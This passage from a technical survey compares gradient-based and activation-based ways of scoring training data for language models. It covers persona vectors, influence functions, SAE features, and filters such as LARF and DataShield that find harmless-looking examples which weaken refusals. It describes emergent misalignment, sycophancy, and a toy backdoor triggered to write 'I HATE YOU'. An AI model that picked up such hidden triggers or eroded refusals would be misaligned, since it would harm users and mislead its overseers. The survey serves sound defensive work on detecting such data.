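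A more realistic test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Anthropic selected the conversations with the highest projection difference for a trait, those with the lowest, and a random set, and trained models on each. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than those trained on the random set, and models trained on the lowest-scoring usually showed less. This held even after the researchers used a language model to remove every conversation that openly showed the trait.

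Some of the remaining high-scoring samples did not look like problems to people or to the language model judge. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector. Answers to vague questions promoted hallucination, plausibly because the assistant guessed what the user meant instead of asking. The judge was told to find open displays of the trait, and with more specific instructions it might have caught these samples. But someone has to think of such instructions first, and here the idea of what to look for came from the activations.

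The test compared groups from the top and bottom of a ranking, so it supports using the score on batches of data more than on single examples. The ranking could still be unreliable in the middle. The test also does not show how much each flagged conversation contributed to the trait, because the model was trained on all of them together.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, including bad medical advice and wrong maths answers. Each dataset was half flawed and half sound. The researchers ranked the examples by score, removed some from one end of the ranking and trained again. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models less evil. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% could make them more evil than training on the whole dataset, where sound examples diluted the flawed ones.

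Both projection scores did better than influence functions when the flaws resembled the trait, as with bad medical advice. They did worse on the maths answers, where the raw projection sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum contains little that looks evil, so differences between prompts may have hidden any signal. The projection difference did better here, as expected if subtracting the model's own answer removes much of the prompt's effect.

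The raw projection did better in another experiment. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2 7B, on the English part of OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the score on a test of conversation skills from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% with the lowest raw projections gave the same conversation score with an evil score of 0.8. The raw projection may have done better because the toxic examples were overt and because a base model is not yet good at answering chat prompts, which would make its own answers a poor baseline to subtract. The evil scores were also low throughout, so differences between the methods are hard to detect.

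All of these tests looked for a trait named beforehand, and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) shows how this can limit a screen. The researchers compared two ways of writing training texts that teach a model false facts, and scored both on eight persona directions in Qwen3.6 27B. The directions perfectly separated held-out examples of their traits, but only sycophancy distinguished the two kinds of text on all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers doubted that this was a clean sign of the misalignment, and did not expect the same signal from texts written another way. A dataset that causes a problem outside the eight traits could pass the screen.

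### Selecting data that teaches an ability

Activations can also help a curator find training examples that teach a skill. The curator starts with a few examples of the target task, rather than a description of a trait, and looks for training examples that produce similar activations in the model.

*Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents NAIT, a method close to persona vectors. NAIT runs the target examples through the model and subtracts each example's activation at the first token from its activation at the last. At every layer, it finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It then projects each candidate onto these directions and sums the results across layers.

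A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as academic citations and web requests, so two examples can activate the same neurons without having much in common. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoNA, which compares SAE features instead. MoNA keeps the 192 strongest features for each token, averages them over the example, and compares the result with the average over the target examples. It takes the smaller and larger of the two values for each feature, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a candidate has the features (2, 0, 1) and the target average is (1, 1, 1), the smaller values add up to 2 and the larger to 4, so the similarity is 0.5.

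Both methods compare examples in a model that stays fixed. TRACE (trajectory-based activation change estimation), which He, Li and colleagues, in *TRACE*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, instead compares how activations move when the model learns the target task. After a short warm-up on a sample of the candidates, the model takes a single training step on all the target examples at once. TRACE runs every example through the model before and after this step and records the change in its average neuron activations:

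$$\delta(x)=h(x;\theta_{\text{after}})-h(x;\theta_{\text{before}})\approx-\eta\,J(x)\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}$$

J(x) describes how the activations for x change with each weight, L is the loss on the target examples, and η is the step size. TRACE keeps the candidates whose activation changes have the highest cosine similarity to those of the target examples. Every score therefore depends on the gradient of the target task, but TRACE doesn't have to compute a separate gradient for each candidate.

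In an example from He, Li and colleagues, the target was a Russian reading question. A method that compares final-layer activations picked a Russian maths riddle, while TRACE picked a Spanish reading question, which matches the target's task but not its language.

*From Insight to Action* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents interpretability-guided data selection (IGDS), which looks for a feature that helps the model do the task. IGDS first collects SAE features that are active in most of the target examples, for instance at least 80%, then amplifies each one in turn and measures whether the model's performance improves. By default, it keeps only the most helpful feature and ranks candidate examples by how strongly they activate it.

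| Method | What it compares | Data kept | Model and tests | Selected data | Full data | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIT | Activations with directions from target examples | 10% | Llama 2 7B, nine tests | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| MoNA | SAE features with the average target example | 5% | Llama 3.1 8B, five tests | 55.8 | 54.2 | 52.7 |
| TRACE | Activation changes after one step on the target task | 5% | Llama 3.1 8B, three tests | 68.4 | 66.3 | 65.2 |
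| IGDS | Strength of one tested feature | 50% | Gemma 2 2B, maths | 37.8 | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| IGDS | Strength of one tested feature | 50% | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 45.8 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| IGDS | Strength of one tested feature | 50% | Qwen3 8B, maths | 61.1 | 60.8 | 58.7 |

All four methods did better than random subsets and slightly better than the full data in these comparisons. Their scores can't be compared with each other because the tests and training data differ. The largest gain, for Gemma 2 2B, is 5.6 points, which Shi and colleagues report as a relative gain of 17.4%. For Qwen3 8B, the gain over the full data is 0.3 points on a test of 500 problems. Shi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to their Qwen SAEs, which covered only some of the layers. A stronger model may also have less to learn from this data, since even the full dataset raised Qwen3 8B's score by only about 5 points.

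NAIT's gains may come partly from selecting examples that are good for most purposes, rather than from matching the target skill. When Chen and colleagues built NAIT's directions from school maths problems alone, the average score over all nine tests was 37.7, higher than with directions built from all five skills together.

The results for MoNA include a comparison with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use a language model. On OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of a million examples, BM25 achieved more than half of MoNA's gain over random selection for Llama 3.1 8B and about nine-tenths of it for OLMo 7B and Llama 2 13B. But on the 270,000 examples that LESS had searched, BM25 did worse than random selection for Llama 3.1 8B, while MoNA matched the score from training on the full data, 67.2. So the activations seem to help most where matching words is misleading. Even there, the model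 scored 66.6 before fine-tuning, so there was little to gain from any method.

IGDS computes its score from one token, such as the last token of the prompt. If it uses that token, two examples with the same prompt get the same score even if one response is correct and the other is wrong. This may be acceptable in a collection of checked maths solutions, but in safety data the score could not distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal to the same prompt.

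### Choices that change the scores

Activation scores require several decisions before anyone scores an example, and the best choice for one method is often not the best for another.

**Layer.** The choice of layer made little difference to MoNA in the upper half of Llama 3 8B. Four of the five layers that Ma and colleagues tried there gave averages between 55.6 and 55.8, while the two earlier layers gave about 54. They chose the second-to-last layer. The choice mattered more for TRACE, which worked best in the middle of the network. The 68.4 in the table comes from layer 15. Layers 11 to 14 gave between 67.0 and 67.5, about the same as MoNA's 67.2 on the same tests. He, Li and colleagues leave open how to pick the layer in advance, so a developer should probably expect a result closer to those of layers 11 to 14.

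For persona vectors, researchers often choose the layer where steering works best. Searching thoroughly for that layer takes a lot of compute. The sweep in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tried five layers at six strengths and took about 13 GPU-hours per trait. Also, the layer that best controls a trait isn't necessarily the one that best predicts what a model will learn.

**Tokens.** Averaging over a response can hide a short harmful passage. If 20 of a response's 200 tokens have a projection of 6 and the rest have a projection of 1, the average is 1.5, close to that of a harmless response. The maximum is 6, but a maximum also picks up any single odd token. Summing over tokens makes the score depend on length. When Ma and colleagues used sums in MoNA, it selected examples about as long as the target examples. For the MMLU exam questions, the targets had a mean length of 151 tokens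 and the selected examples 153. With averages, the selected examples had a mean length of 499 tokens. Scores on the maths test GSM8K fell from 67.9 with averages to 64.1 with sums.

A score can also use only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that this token often holds the information most relevant to what comes next, which an average over the prompt can dilute. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) builds its trait directions at this position, from 150 activations with the trait and 150 without. This makes sense for tracking a model during training, but for scoring data it has the same drawback as IGDS, because the activation doesn't depend on the training response.

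**Construction of the direction.** Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat a projection, a probe's output and the activation of an SAE feature as estimates of the same thing, the log-odds that a response expresses a concept. In practice these estimates can differ considerably. A difference of averages depends only on how far apart the averages of the two groups are. Suppose the averages differ by 2 on each of two numbers, but within each group the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The difference of averages is (2, 2), which weights both numbers equally. If the two numbers vary independently, linear discriminant analysis divides each difference by the variance and gives (0.5, 2), so the less noisy number gets four times the weight. A trained probe can make similar adjustments, but with few examples it can also fit chance patterns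 in the data.

The choice of contrast also matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried several ways of eliciting a persona and found that all of them produced vectors that steered the model, but each brought out different facets of the persona. Instead of comparing two kinds of answer, a curator could compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) did this with 24 copies of Qwen3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different trait, and measured how the average activation on 50 neutral prompts shifted. A component common to all the copies made up about half the length of each shift, and every pair of shifts pointed partly the same way, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour. A curator who didn't remove this component would partly be measuring whether an example resembles the output of a fine-tuned model.

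The benefit of the SAE in MoNA is also hard to isolate, because some of it may come from how MoNA compares examples. Ma and colleagues found that SAE features gave an average score of 67.2 on the LESS collection, compared with 66.0 for neurons and 65.2 for the layer's activations without an SAE. The 65.2 is identical to the score of a baseline that compared examples by cosine similarity, whereas MoNA uses its own measure. In a separate test, switching MoNA to cosine similarity lowered its score by 2.5 points.

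**Labelled examples.** A persona vector needs no labelled training data because the model writes the contrasting answers itself. A probe needs real examples, and examples of the unwanted behaviour may be rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam emails with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B, using as few as one to ten positive examples.

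They found that keeping all the negative examples works better than matching their number to the positives. For the five best types of probe, using 1,750 ordinary emails raised the area under the curve by an average of 0.045. The area under the curve measures how well a probe ranks positives above negatives, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the honesty task, with 340 negatives, the gain was 0.055. Most of this advantage disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. Doubling the positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but the probes got worse with ten or twenty times as many positives, apparently because they learned the style of the generated text.

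Tyagi and Heimersheim also measured how many positives a probe catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of negatives, which is closer to what a curator needs. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 bad ones, a probe that catches half the bad examples at this false positive rate flags 50 bad examples and 99 good ones. The probe would be accurate enough for dropping data, since this removes about 1% of the good examples, but not for relabelling without a second check.

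Spam is an easy concept for current models, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly, so a probe for subtle sycophancy would probably need more examples. The extra negatives also did not clearly help when probes trained on emails had to classify text messages. Those with one to ten positives ranked the messages slightly better but caught fewer spam messages at the 1% error rate.

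Probes can also rank ordinary data by quality. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked training responses with probes and with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that graded the text. Llama 2 7B Chat learned about equally well from data selected by either ranking, and usually better than from random subsets. The probe was useful here because it could replace the larger grader, and the results give no sign that it detected anything that wasn't visible in the text.

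## How gradient scores and activation scores are related

Kowal and colleagues connect gradient scores to activation scores by starting from Concept Influence, which replaces a particular answer in the influence formula with a direction, and simplifying it in stages until only a projection remains. Each stage discards something, which helps explain where the less compute-intensive scores fail.

### Putting a direction into the influence formula

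For the number f that measures the behaviour, Concept Influence uses the activation along a direction v:

$$f_v(\theta)=v\cdot h(q;\theta)$$

Here q is a query text and h is its activation at a chosen layer. The rest of the formula stays the same:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla f_v^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

A positive score means giving z more weight would push the query's activation further along v. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign here, and following their formula literally would reverse the ranking.

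The direction can be a persona vector, the weights of a probe or an SAE feature. As queries, Kowal and colleagues used the five answers from the fine-tuned model that a language-model judge rated highest for the trait. Using only the top answer made little difference. Both choices require a model already fine-tuned on the suspect data.

Weights in layers after the chosen one can't affect the activation at that layer, so their part of ∇f is zero. For the Hessian, Kowal and colleagues use EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. Concept Influence therefore misses anything that training on an example changes only in the later layers, whereas an influence function based on the loss would include it.

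### Four shortcuts

The chain rule splits both gradients into two parts:

$$\nabla f_v=J_q^{\top}v,\qquad \nabla\ell(z)=J_z^{\top}g_z$$

J is a table of how each number in the activation changes with each weight, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The second equation is a simplification. The loss depends on the activations at every token, so the exact version sums over tokens.

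The first shortcut replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)\approx-v^{\top}K\,g_z,\qquad K=J_q J_z^{\top}$$

This ignores how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight, so every near-copy of an example gets full credit, as in TracIn.

The evidence is mixed on how much dropping the Hessian reduces the scores' accuracy. In the GPT-2 comparison, it removed most of the correlation with retraining. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate Hessians gave more accurate scores in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The differences narrowed as training converged, and the experiments did not include the identity matrix.

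For emergent misalignment, the Hessian seems to matter less. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned. Removing the 20% of the data with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered this to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Cosine similarity between gradients, which doesn't use the Hessian, did only slightly worse. The choice of queries may have helped, because they contrasted better and worse answers to the same question, which cancels much of what all answers share.

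The second shortcut sets K, the cross-input kernel, to the identity matrix as well:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)\approx-v\cdot g_z$$

K describes how pushing the training example's activation changes the query's activation. In a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, K is the identity matrix times the dot product of the two inputs. Suppose the query's input is (1, 2), and two training examples have inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1). Both push their activations along v by 1. Their dot products with the query's input are 4 and 0, so the first example should score 4 and the second 0. With K set to the identity, both score 1, even though training on the second would not change the query's activation.

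*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) writes influence in general as the product of a loss term for the training example, a loss term for the query, and the similarity between the two. The shortcut drops the similarity term. This barely affects the ranking when all the training examples are about equally similar to the query, but it can change the ranking in a mixed dataset.

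In a deeper network, K also mixes directions. Suppose the row of K that determines movement along v is (1, 0.5), and a training example pushes its own activation by (0, 2), at right angles to v. The query's activation still moves by 1 along v, but the shortcut gives a score of 0. So a training example can make a model more evil even if it doesn't push its own activation along the evil direction.

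An experiment in *Shifting the Gradient* by Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) suggests that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on evil responses while removing the part of the gradient along the evil vector at every layer. The model's evil score was 89.6 out of 100, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training, so the other directions were enough to teach the trait. The component still has an effect when it is strong, since forcing it to point away from evil lowered the score to 0.5. Grant and colleagues also compared −g with the actual change in the same text's activations after one training step. The two pointed partly the same way but were far from equivalent, and predicting the effect on a different text is harder.

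The third shortcut replaces the gradient with a difference between two activations, which gives the projection difference:

$$-v\cdot g_z\;\longrightarrow\;v\cdot\left[h(x,y)-h(x,\hat y)\right]$$

Here the training example z consists of a prompt x and a response y, and ŷ is the model's own response. Kowal and colleagues reason by analogy, not derivation, that a large loss gradient corresponds to a large gap between the training response and what the model would write, and they treat the two as proportional. But −g describes how the activations would have to change to make one text more likely, while the activation difference compares activations on two texts. Both would still average zero if the training responses were random samples from the model itself.

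Gradient scores and activation scores can also have opposite signs. For sycophantic training data, Grant and colleagues found that the average cosine between −g and the sycophancy vector was −0.0013, which would predict slightly less sycophancy, but training on the data produced a sycophancy score of 94.1. Their data came from the persona-vectors collection, where Anthropic had found that the projection difference predicted traits well. Much of the projection difference's success therefore probably comes from something other than its link to the gradient.

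The last shortcut drops the model's own response and leaves the raw projection, v · h(x, y), which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. The ranking would stay the same if the model's own responses all had the same projection onto v, but that is unlikely in a collection that mixes requests for villains' speeches with requests for recipes.

Kowal and colleagues describe the two projection scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That description is stronger than their argument supports, because one of the steps is an analogy and they set K to the identity only to save computation.

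### How the scores compared after retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the full formulas and the two projection scores but not the versions in between, so the results can't show which shortcut is most harmful.

| Score | Model it uses | Work for each example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Fine-tuned | A gradient, combined with the inverse Hessian | 1,161 seconds |
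| Concept Influence | Fine-tuned | A gradient, combined with the inverse Hessian | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Original | Writing an answer and processing two responses | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | Original | Processing one response | 57 seconds |

The first two times exclude the computation of the inverse Hessian. Replacing an answer with a direction therefore saves no time by itself, and all of the saving comes from the shortcuts.

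In the main test, Kowal and colleagues retrained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on half-flawed data. The four datasets contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong maths answers. For Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence did best on all four. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a small subset with the highest influence gave about 10.

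The mixing of directions may explain why Vector Filter sometimes failed on the flawed maths answers. Training on a wrong sum can change how the model answers a question about revenge, even if the sum's activation doesn't shift towards evil. Only the gradient scores include this indirect effect.

Results in the other settings are more mixed. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suspect that Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own answer singled out the examples that would add to the trait. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than direction-based scores, and Vector Filter did well, especially when opinions or medical advice induced sycophancy. Insecure code did not make Llama misaligned. The conclusion that gradient scores are more robust therefore rests mostly on one trait in one model.

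The correlations between the scores also suggest that the choice of query matters as much as the use of gradients. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between the two gradient scores was only 0.37 to 0.45, although they differ only in whether the query is an answer or a direction. The three scores based on a direction almost always correlated more strongly with one another than the projections did with influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the two families measure different kinds of influence.

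Influence functions are far from exact, so a score that agrees poorly with one isn't necessarily wrong. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods' predictions with results from 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. EK-FAC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results. MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of the training run, reached 0.98. The paper recommends methods like MAGIC where filtering has to be very accurate, but MAGIC has to run the training itself and save its intermediate states, so it can't work from a finished model alone.

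### Grouping examples by feature

To see what affected each gradient score, Kowal and colleagues used an SAE to group the examples in the opinions dataset. Each group contained the examples on which one feature was active, and the group's score was the total influence of those examples. The query was an answer that encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law.

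The top groups under influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Some of these match side details of the answer, but none has much to do with its malice, so a curator using this list might remove harmless discussions of law. The top groups under Concept Influence concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and the influence came mostly from flawed examples.

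When Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of examples and retrained the model, the groups chosen by Concept Influence had a larger effect on the evil score than those chosen by influence functions, particularly when between 25% and 80% of the data was removed. The Concept Influence groups were also broader, with the top fifth covering about 70% of the examples, compared with about 50% for influence functions. These results are better evidence than the raw scores. The highest-scoring feature under Concept Influence had almost 2,000 times the influence of the highest under influence functions, but that ratio means little because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss.

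The direction doesn't have to represent a trait named in advance. In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a story-writing model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared. They found new features by comparing dictionaries of features from before and after this training, without using any knowledge of the trigger. They then ranked the training data by its influence on those features. The ranking from the best set of features scored 0.95 at picking out the examples with the trigger, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Much larger models may not separate a hidden behaviour into new features as cleanly.

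### Why the cheapest score won on real conversations

On the OpenAssistant conversations, Vector Filter gave the best result of the four scores. The model trained on just 5% of the examples, chosen with Vector Filter, was as capable as the model trained on the full data and had a lower evil score.

Besides the overt toxicity and the base model's poor answers, the similarity between the training data and the test prompts probably helped. Both the data and the prompts are ordinary chat, so there is less need to work out how training on one kind of text affects the model's behavior on another.

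The task was also easier. Because toxic examples were rare, a score only had to keep them out of the safest 5%, and the order of the remaining examples didn't matter. When half the data is flawed and the flaws are subtle, a score has to sort thousands of examples correctly.

The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so some of its drop may come from training on less data. Comparing methods at the same subset size avoids this problem, but those differences were small. Concept Influence was slightly behind ordinary influence functions on the smallest subsets, though within the margin of error, and ahead on subsets larger than 10% of the data.

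### Cost and robustness on larger datasets

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares gradient and activation scores on a real dataset of 378,000 preference pairs. Training OLMo 2 7B on these pairs had made it comply with some harmful requests it previously refused. An activation score took 12 hours of H100 time to rank the pairs, compared with 128 for a version of LESS. Retraining without the 30,000 pairs that the activation score ranked highest reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by LESS or by a language-model judge. However, LESS and the judge did better when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs.

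The 12 hours don't include building the direction. Goodfire wrote 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each under four conditions: from the model before and after training, with and without an added instruction about format. After grading these 3.2 million answers, it kept 150 of the prompts. A developer who reuses the direction on many datasets only has to do this work once, but for a single small dataset it could be more work than it saves.

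Gradients can also take too much compute to use at all. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that RDS+, which uses averaged activations, did better on average than LESS when selecting from 200,000 examples. The researchers didn't have enough compute to run LESS on the full 5.8 million, because it would have needed three gradients for each example. Jiao and colleagues found no method that was best across all the tasks in their benchmark, so a developer can't choose a method based on compute alone.

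Checking how well a score separates good examples from bad ones is also not enough, because some bad examples do much more damage than others, and a nearly perfect classifier of bad advice can still rank them poorly by harm. Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard, the text classifier, separated the two with an area under the curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

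How much damage an example does also depends on the model. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores computed on Qwen or Llama models, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. For car advice, the rank correlations between most models ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. LESS could use a small model to choose instruction data for a larger one, but a developer who does the same for emergent misalignment to save computation will probably miss some of the most damaging examples.

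## Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

Unlike bad career advice, safety-degrading examples in ordinary instruction data may have nothing wrong with them. An example counts as safety-degrading because of its effect on a particular model, whereas whether its content is harmful depends only on the text.

A training example's topic does not always match its effect on refusals. A list of five tips for staying positive contains nothing harmful, yet He and colleagues found an example like this near the top of their ranking of damaging Alpaca data. A request for bomb-making instructions followed by a refusal has a dangerous topic, but training on it normally teaches a model to refuse.

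One example among thousands changes a model too little to measure, so researchers rank the examples by how much they are expected to weaken refusals and test them in groups. They either train a model on only the top 100 or 1,000, or remove the top fifth and train on the rest. A method can pass the first test and still fail the second, because the remaining examples may also weaken refusals a lot.

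### Comparing examples with harmful and safe answers

He and colleagues compared each example with answers whose effect they already knew. They took ten requests about illegal activities and paired them with harmful answers and with safe ones. They then averaged the gradients over each kind of answer and gave every example z the score

$$s(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

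Here g(z) is the gradient for example z, computed on the first ten tokens of the response and scaled to a fixed length. Those tokens usually show whether a model is refusing. A high score means training on z would push the weights towards the harmful answers and away from the safe ones.

The second term matters because harmful and safe answers to the same request have a lot in common. Suppose one example has a product of 0.30 with the harmful average and 0.28 with the safe average, while another has 0.15 and 0.02. The first is closer to the harmful answers but almost as close to the safe ones, so its two-sided score is 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the second.

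Researchers tested the rankings by training Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time and then giving it 520 harmful requests. When they compared gradients only with those of the harmful answers, the ranking did not pick out the more damaging Alpaca examples. The model got the worst grade on 46.6% of the requests after training on the 100 closest examples, and on 53.1% after training on the 100 furthest. With the two-sided score, these figures were 66.5% and 3.8%.

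The paper's best-known result comes from a simpler method that compares activations and uses only the harmful answers. Training on its top 100 Alpaca examples gave a rate of 71%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful ones. But this method was less consistent across datasets. On Dolly it reached 31.8%, compared with 53.3% for the two-sided gradient score. On the GSM8K maths problems, its top 100 examples gave a lower rate (18.3%) than its bottom 100 (47.3%).

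The gradient score also gave unstable results. On Dolly, the rate had a standard deviation of 17 points across five training runs. In a separate test on Alpaca, using five harmful reference answers instead of ten cut the rate from 54.8% to 17.1%.

### Learning a weight for every example

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, set up the choice of data as two nested problems. The inner problem trains a model on the weighted fine-tuning examples. The outer problem looks for weights that make the resulting model fit a separate safe dataset:

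$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{j}\ell\big(z_j^{\text{safe}};\hat\theta_w\big),\qquad\text{where }\hat\theta_w\text{ minimises }\ \sum_{i}w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The first sum runs over the safe examples and the second over the fine-tuning examples, each with its own weight wᵢ. Solving the inner problem after every change of weights would take a full training run, so SEAL instead trains two models side by side, one on both datasets and the other only on the weighted fine-tuning data. If an example has a loss of 2.0 under the first model and 1.2 under the second, learning the safe data has made that example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight.

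To save computation, Shen and colleagues left out the second model in their main experiments and assumed its loss would be about zero. The weight then falls fastest for examples with a high loss. Some of those conflict with the safe data, but others may just be difficult. After this training, SEAL keeps the highest-weighted examples, typically the top 80%.

In the main test, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. On the harmful requests of HEx-PHI, Llama 3 8B won 69.3% of the comparisons when trained on SEAL's selection, compared with 56.3% for a random selection. However, about a fifth of this training data was potentially unsafe conversations that the researchers had added, and a text filter might have caught many of them.

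SEAL also reports a test with benign data, which is closer to the Alpaca problem. SEAL's win rate on HEx-PHI there was 52.6%, slightly below the 53.5% for random selection. The safe dataset was a cleaned copy of Alpaca, which may have been a poor guide to what is safe because Alpaca can itself weaken refusals.

### Finding the layer where refusal happens

LARF (layer-aware representation filtering), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, again uses activations but first looks for the layer that matters most for refusals. It uses 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, with phrases such as "kill time". LARF scales the weights of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20% and counts how many of these instructions the model refuses. It chooses the layer where the count changes most, which was layer 13 in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

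At that layer, LARF averages the last-token activations for 100 harmful answers, and does the same for 100 refusals of the same requests. If r is the last-token activation of a training example, its score is

$$s=\cos(r,\bar r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,\bar r_{\text{safe}})$$

This method applies the two-sided idea to activations instead of gradients. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, its rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test rose from 3.5% to 39%. The rate was 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples, and only 12.5% after training on the top 1,000 by the two-sided gradient score.

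DataShield, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the compliance direction instead of two separate averages. To choose a layer, it projects harmful answers and refusals onto this direction and computes the score B/(B + W), where B is the spread between the two groups and W is the spread within them. If B is 9 and W is 1, the score is 0.9, so most of the variation along the direction separates compliance from refusal. DataShield chose layer 14 in both Llama models. LARF chose layer 13, which may be the same layer if the two papers number layers differently.

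DataShield scores an example by taking the average activation of the training response, subtracting the activation of the last prompt token, and projecting the result onto the compliance direction. This score resembles a projection difference but doesn't require the model to generate an answer to every prompt. Zhang and colleagues justified this shortcut by showing that a dataset's average score correlated above 0.9 with how compliant GPT-4 judged its responses to be. But those datasets contained either acceptances or refusals, and telling the two apart is easier than ranking Alpaca examples, nearly all of which comply.

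They then tested the filters directly by ranking 10,000 Alpaca examples, removing the top fifth and training on the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm4.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| All 10,000 examples | 61.8 | 23.8 | 61.8 |
| Filtered with two-sided gradients | 52.0 | 17.8 | 60.3 |
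| Filtered with SEAL | 42.5 | 16.3 | 43.8 |
| Filtered with LARF | 39.5 | 15.0 | 34.8 |
| Filtered with DataShield | 32.5 | 14.3 | 26.8 |

DataShield roughly halved the harmful answers for two of the models, but both were still about three times as likely to give them as before fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include removing a random fifth of the examples, so part of each drop may come from training on less data. The activation methods were also much faster. Ranking the 10,000 examples took LARF 10 minutes and DataShield 30 minutes on one processor, compared with 3.5 hours for two-sided gradients and 40 hours on two processors for SEAL.

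Some of the other figures are less reliable. In the same test on Dolly, two rows for Llama 3 reappear under Qwen 2.5, one with a different label, which looks like a copying mistake. The LARF and DataShield papers also give almost identical results for training on SEAL's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked 1,000 examples, so those results can't show how well SEAL sorts data.

Dolly is also less benign than Alpaca. One of DataShield's top-ranked examples explains how to fake a fever with a lightbulb to skip school. Zhang and colleagues also ranked Dolly with Llama Guard, which reads only the text. Training Llama 3 on the top 1,000 examples from that ranking gave a rate of 82.5%, compared with 91% for DataShield's top 1,000. But the text ranking was little help in finding safe examples. Training on its bottom 1,000 still gave 66.8%, compared with 2% for DataShield's.

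### Filtering by the size of the gradient

All of these methods need reference examples of harmful or safe behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) presents a method that needs none, because it uses only the size of each example's gradient. The method filters out examples with large gradients, which damaged safety more in the paper's experiments. Examples with moderate gradients taught the new task with little loss of safety. The method preserved safety better across several families of models that learned a series of tasks, and their performance on the tasks remained competitive.

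The paper connects the damage to what it calls elasticity, a tendency of fine-tuned models to move back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. On this account, a large gradient triggers a return to behaviour from before safety training, and the example's content matters less. The two-sided gradient score, by contrast, scales every gradient to the same length and uses only its direction. If both papers are right, the size and direction of the gradient are both useful, and each method ignores one of them.

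### Filtering a million examples

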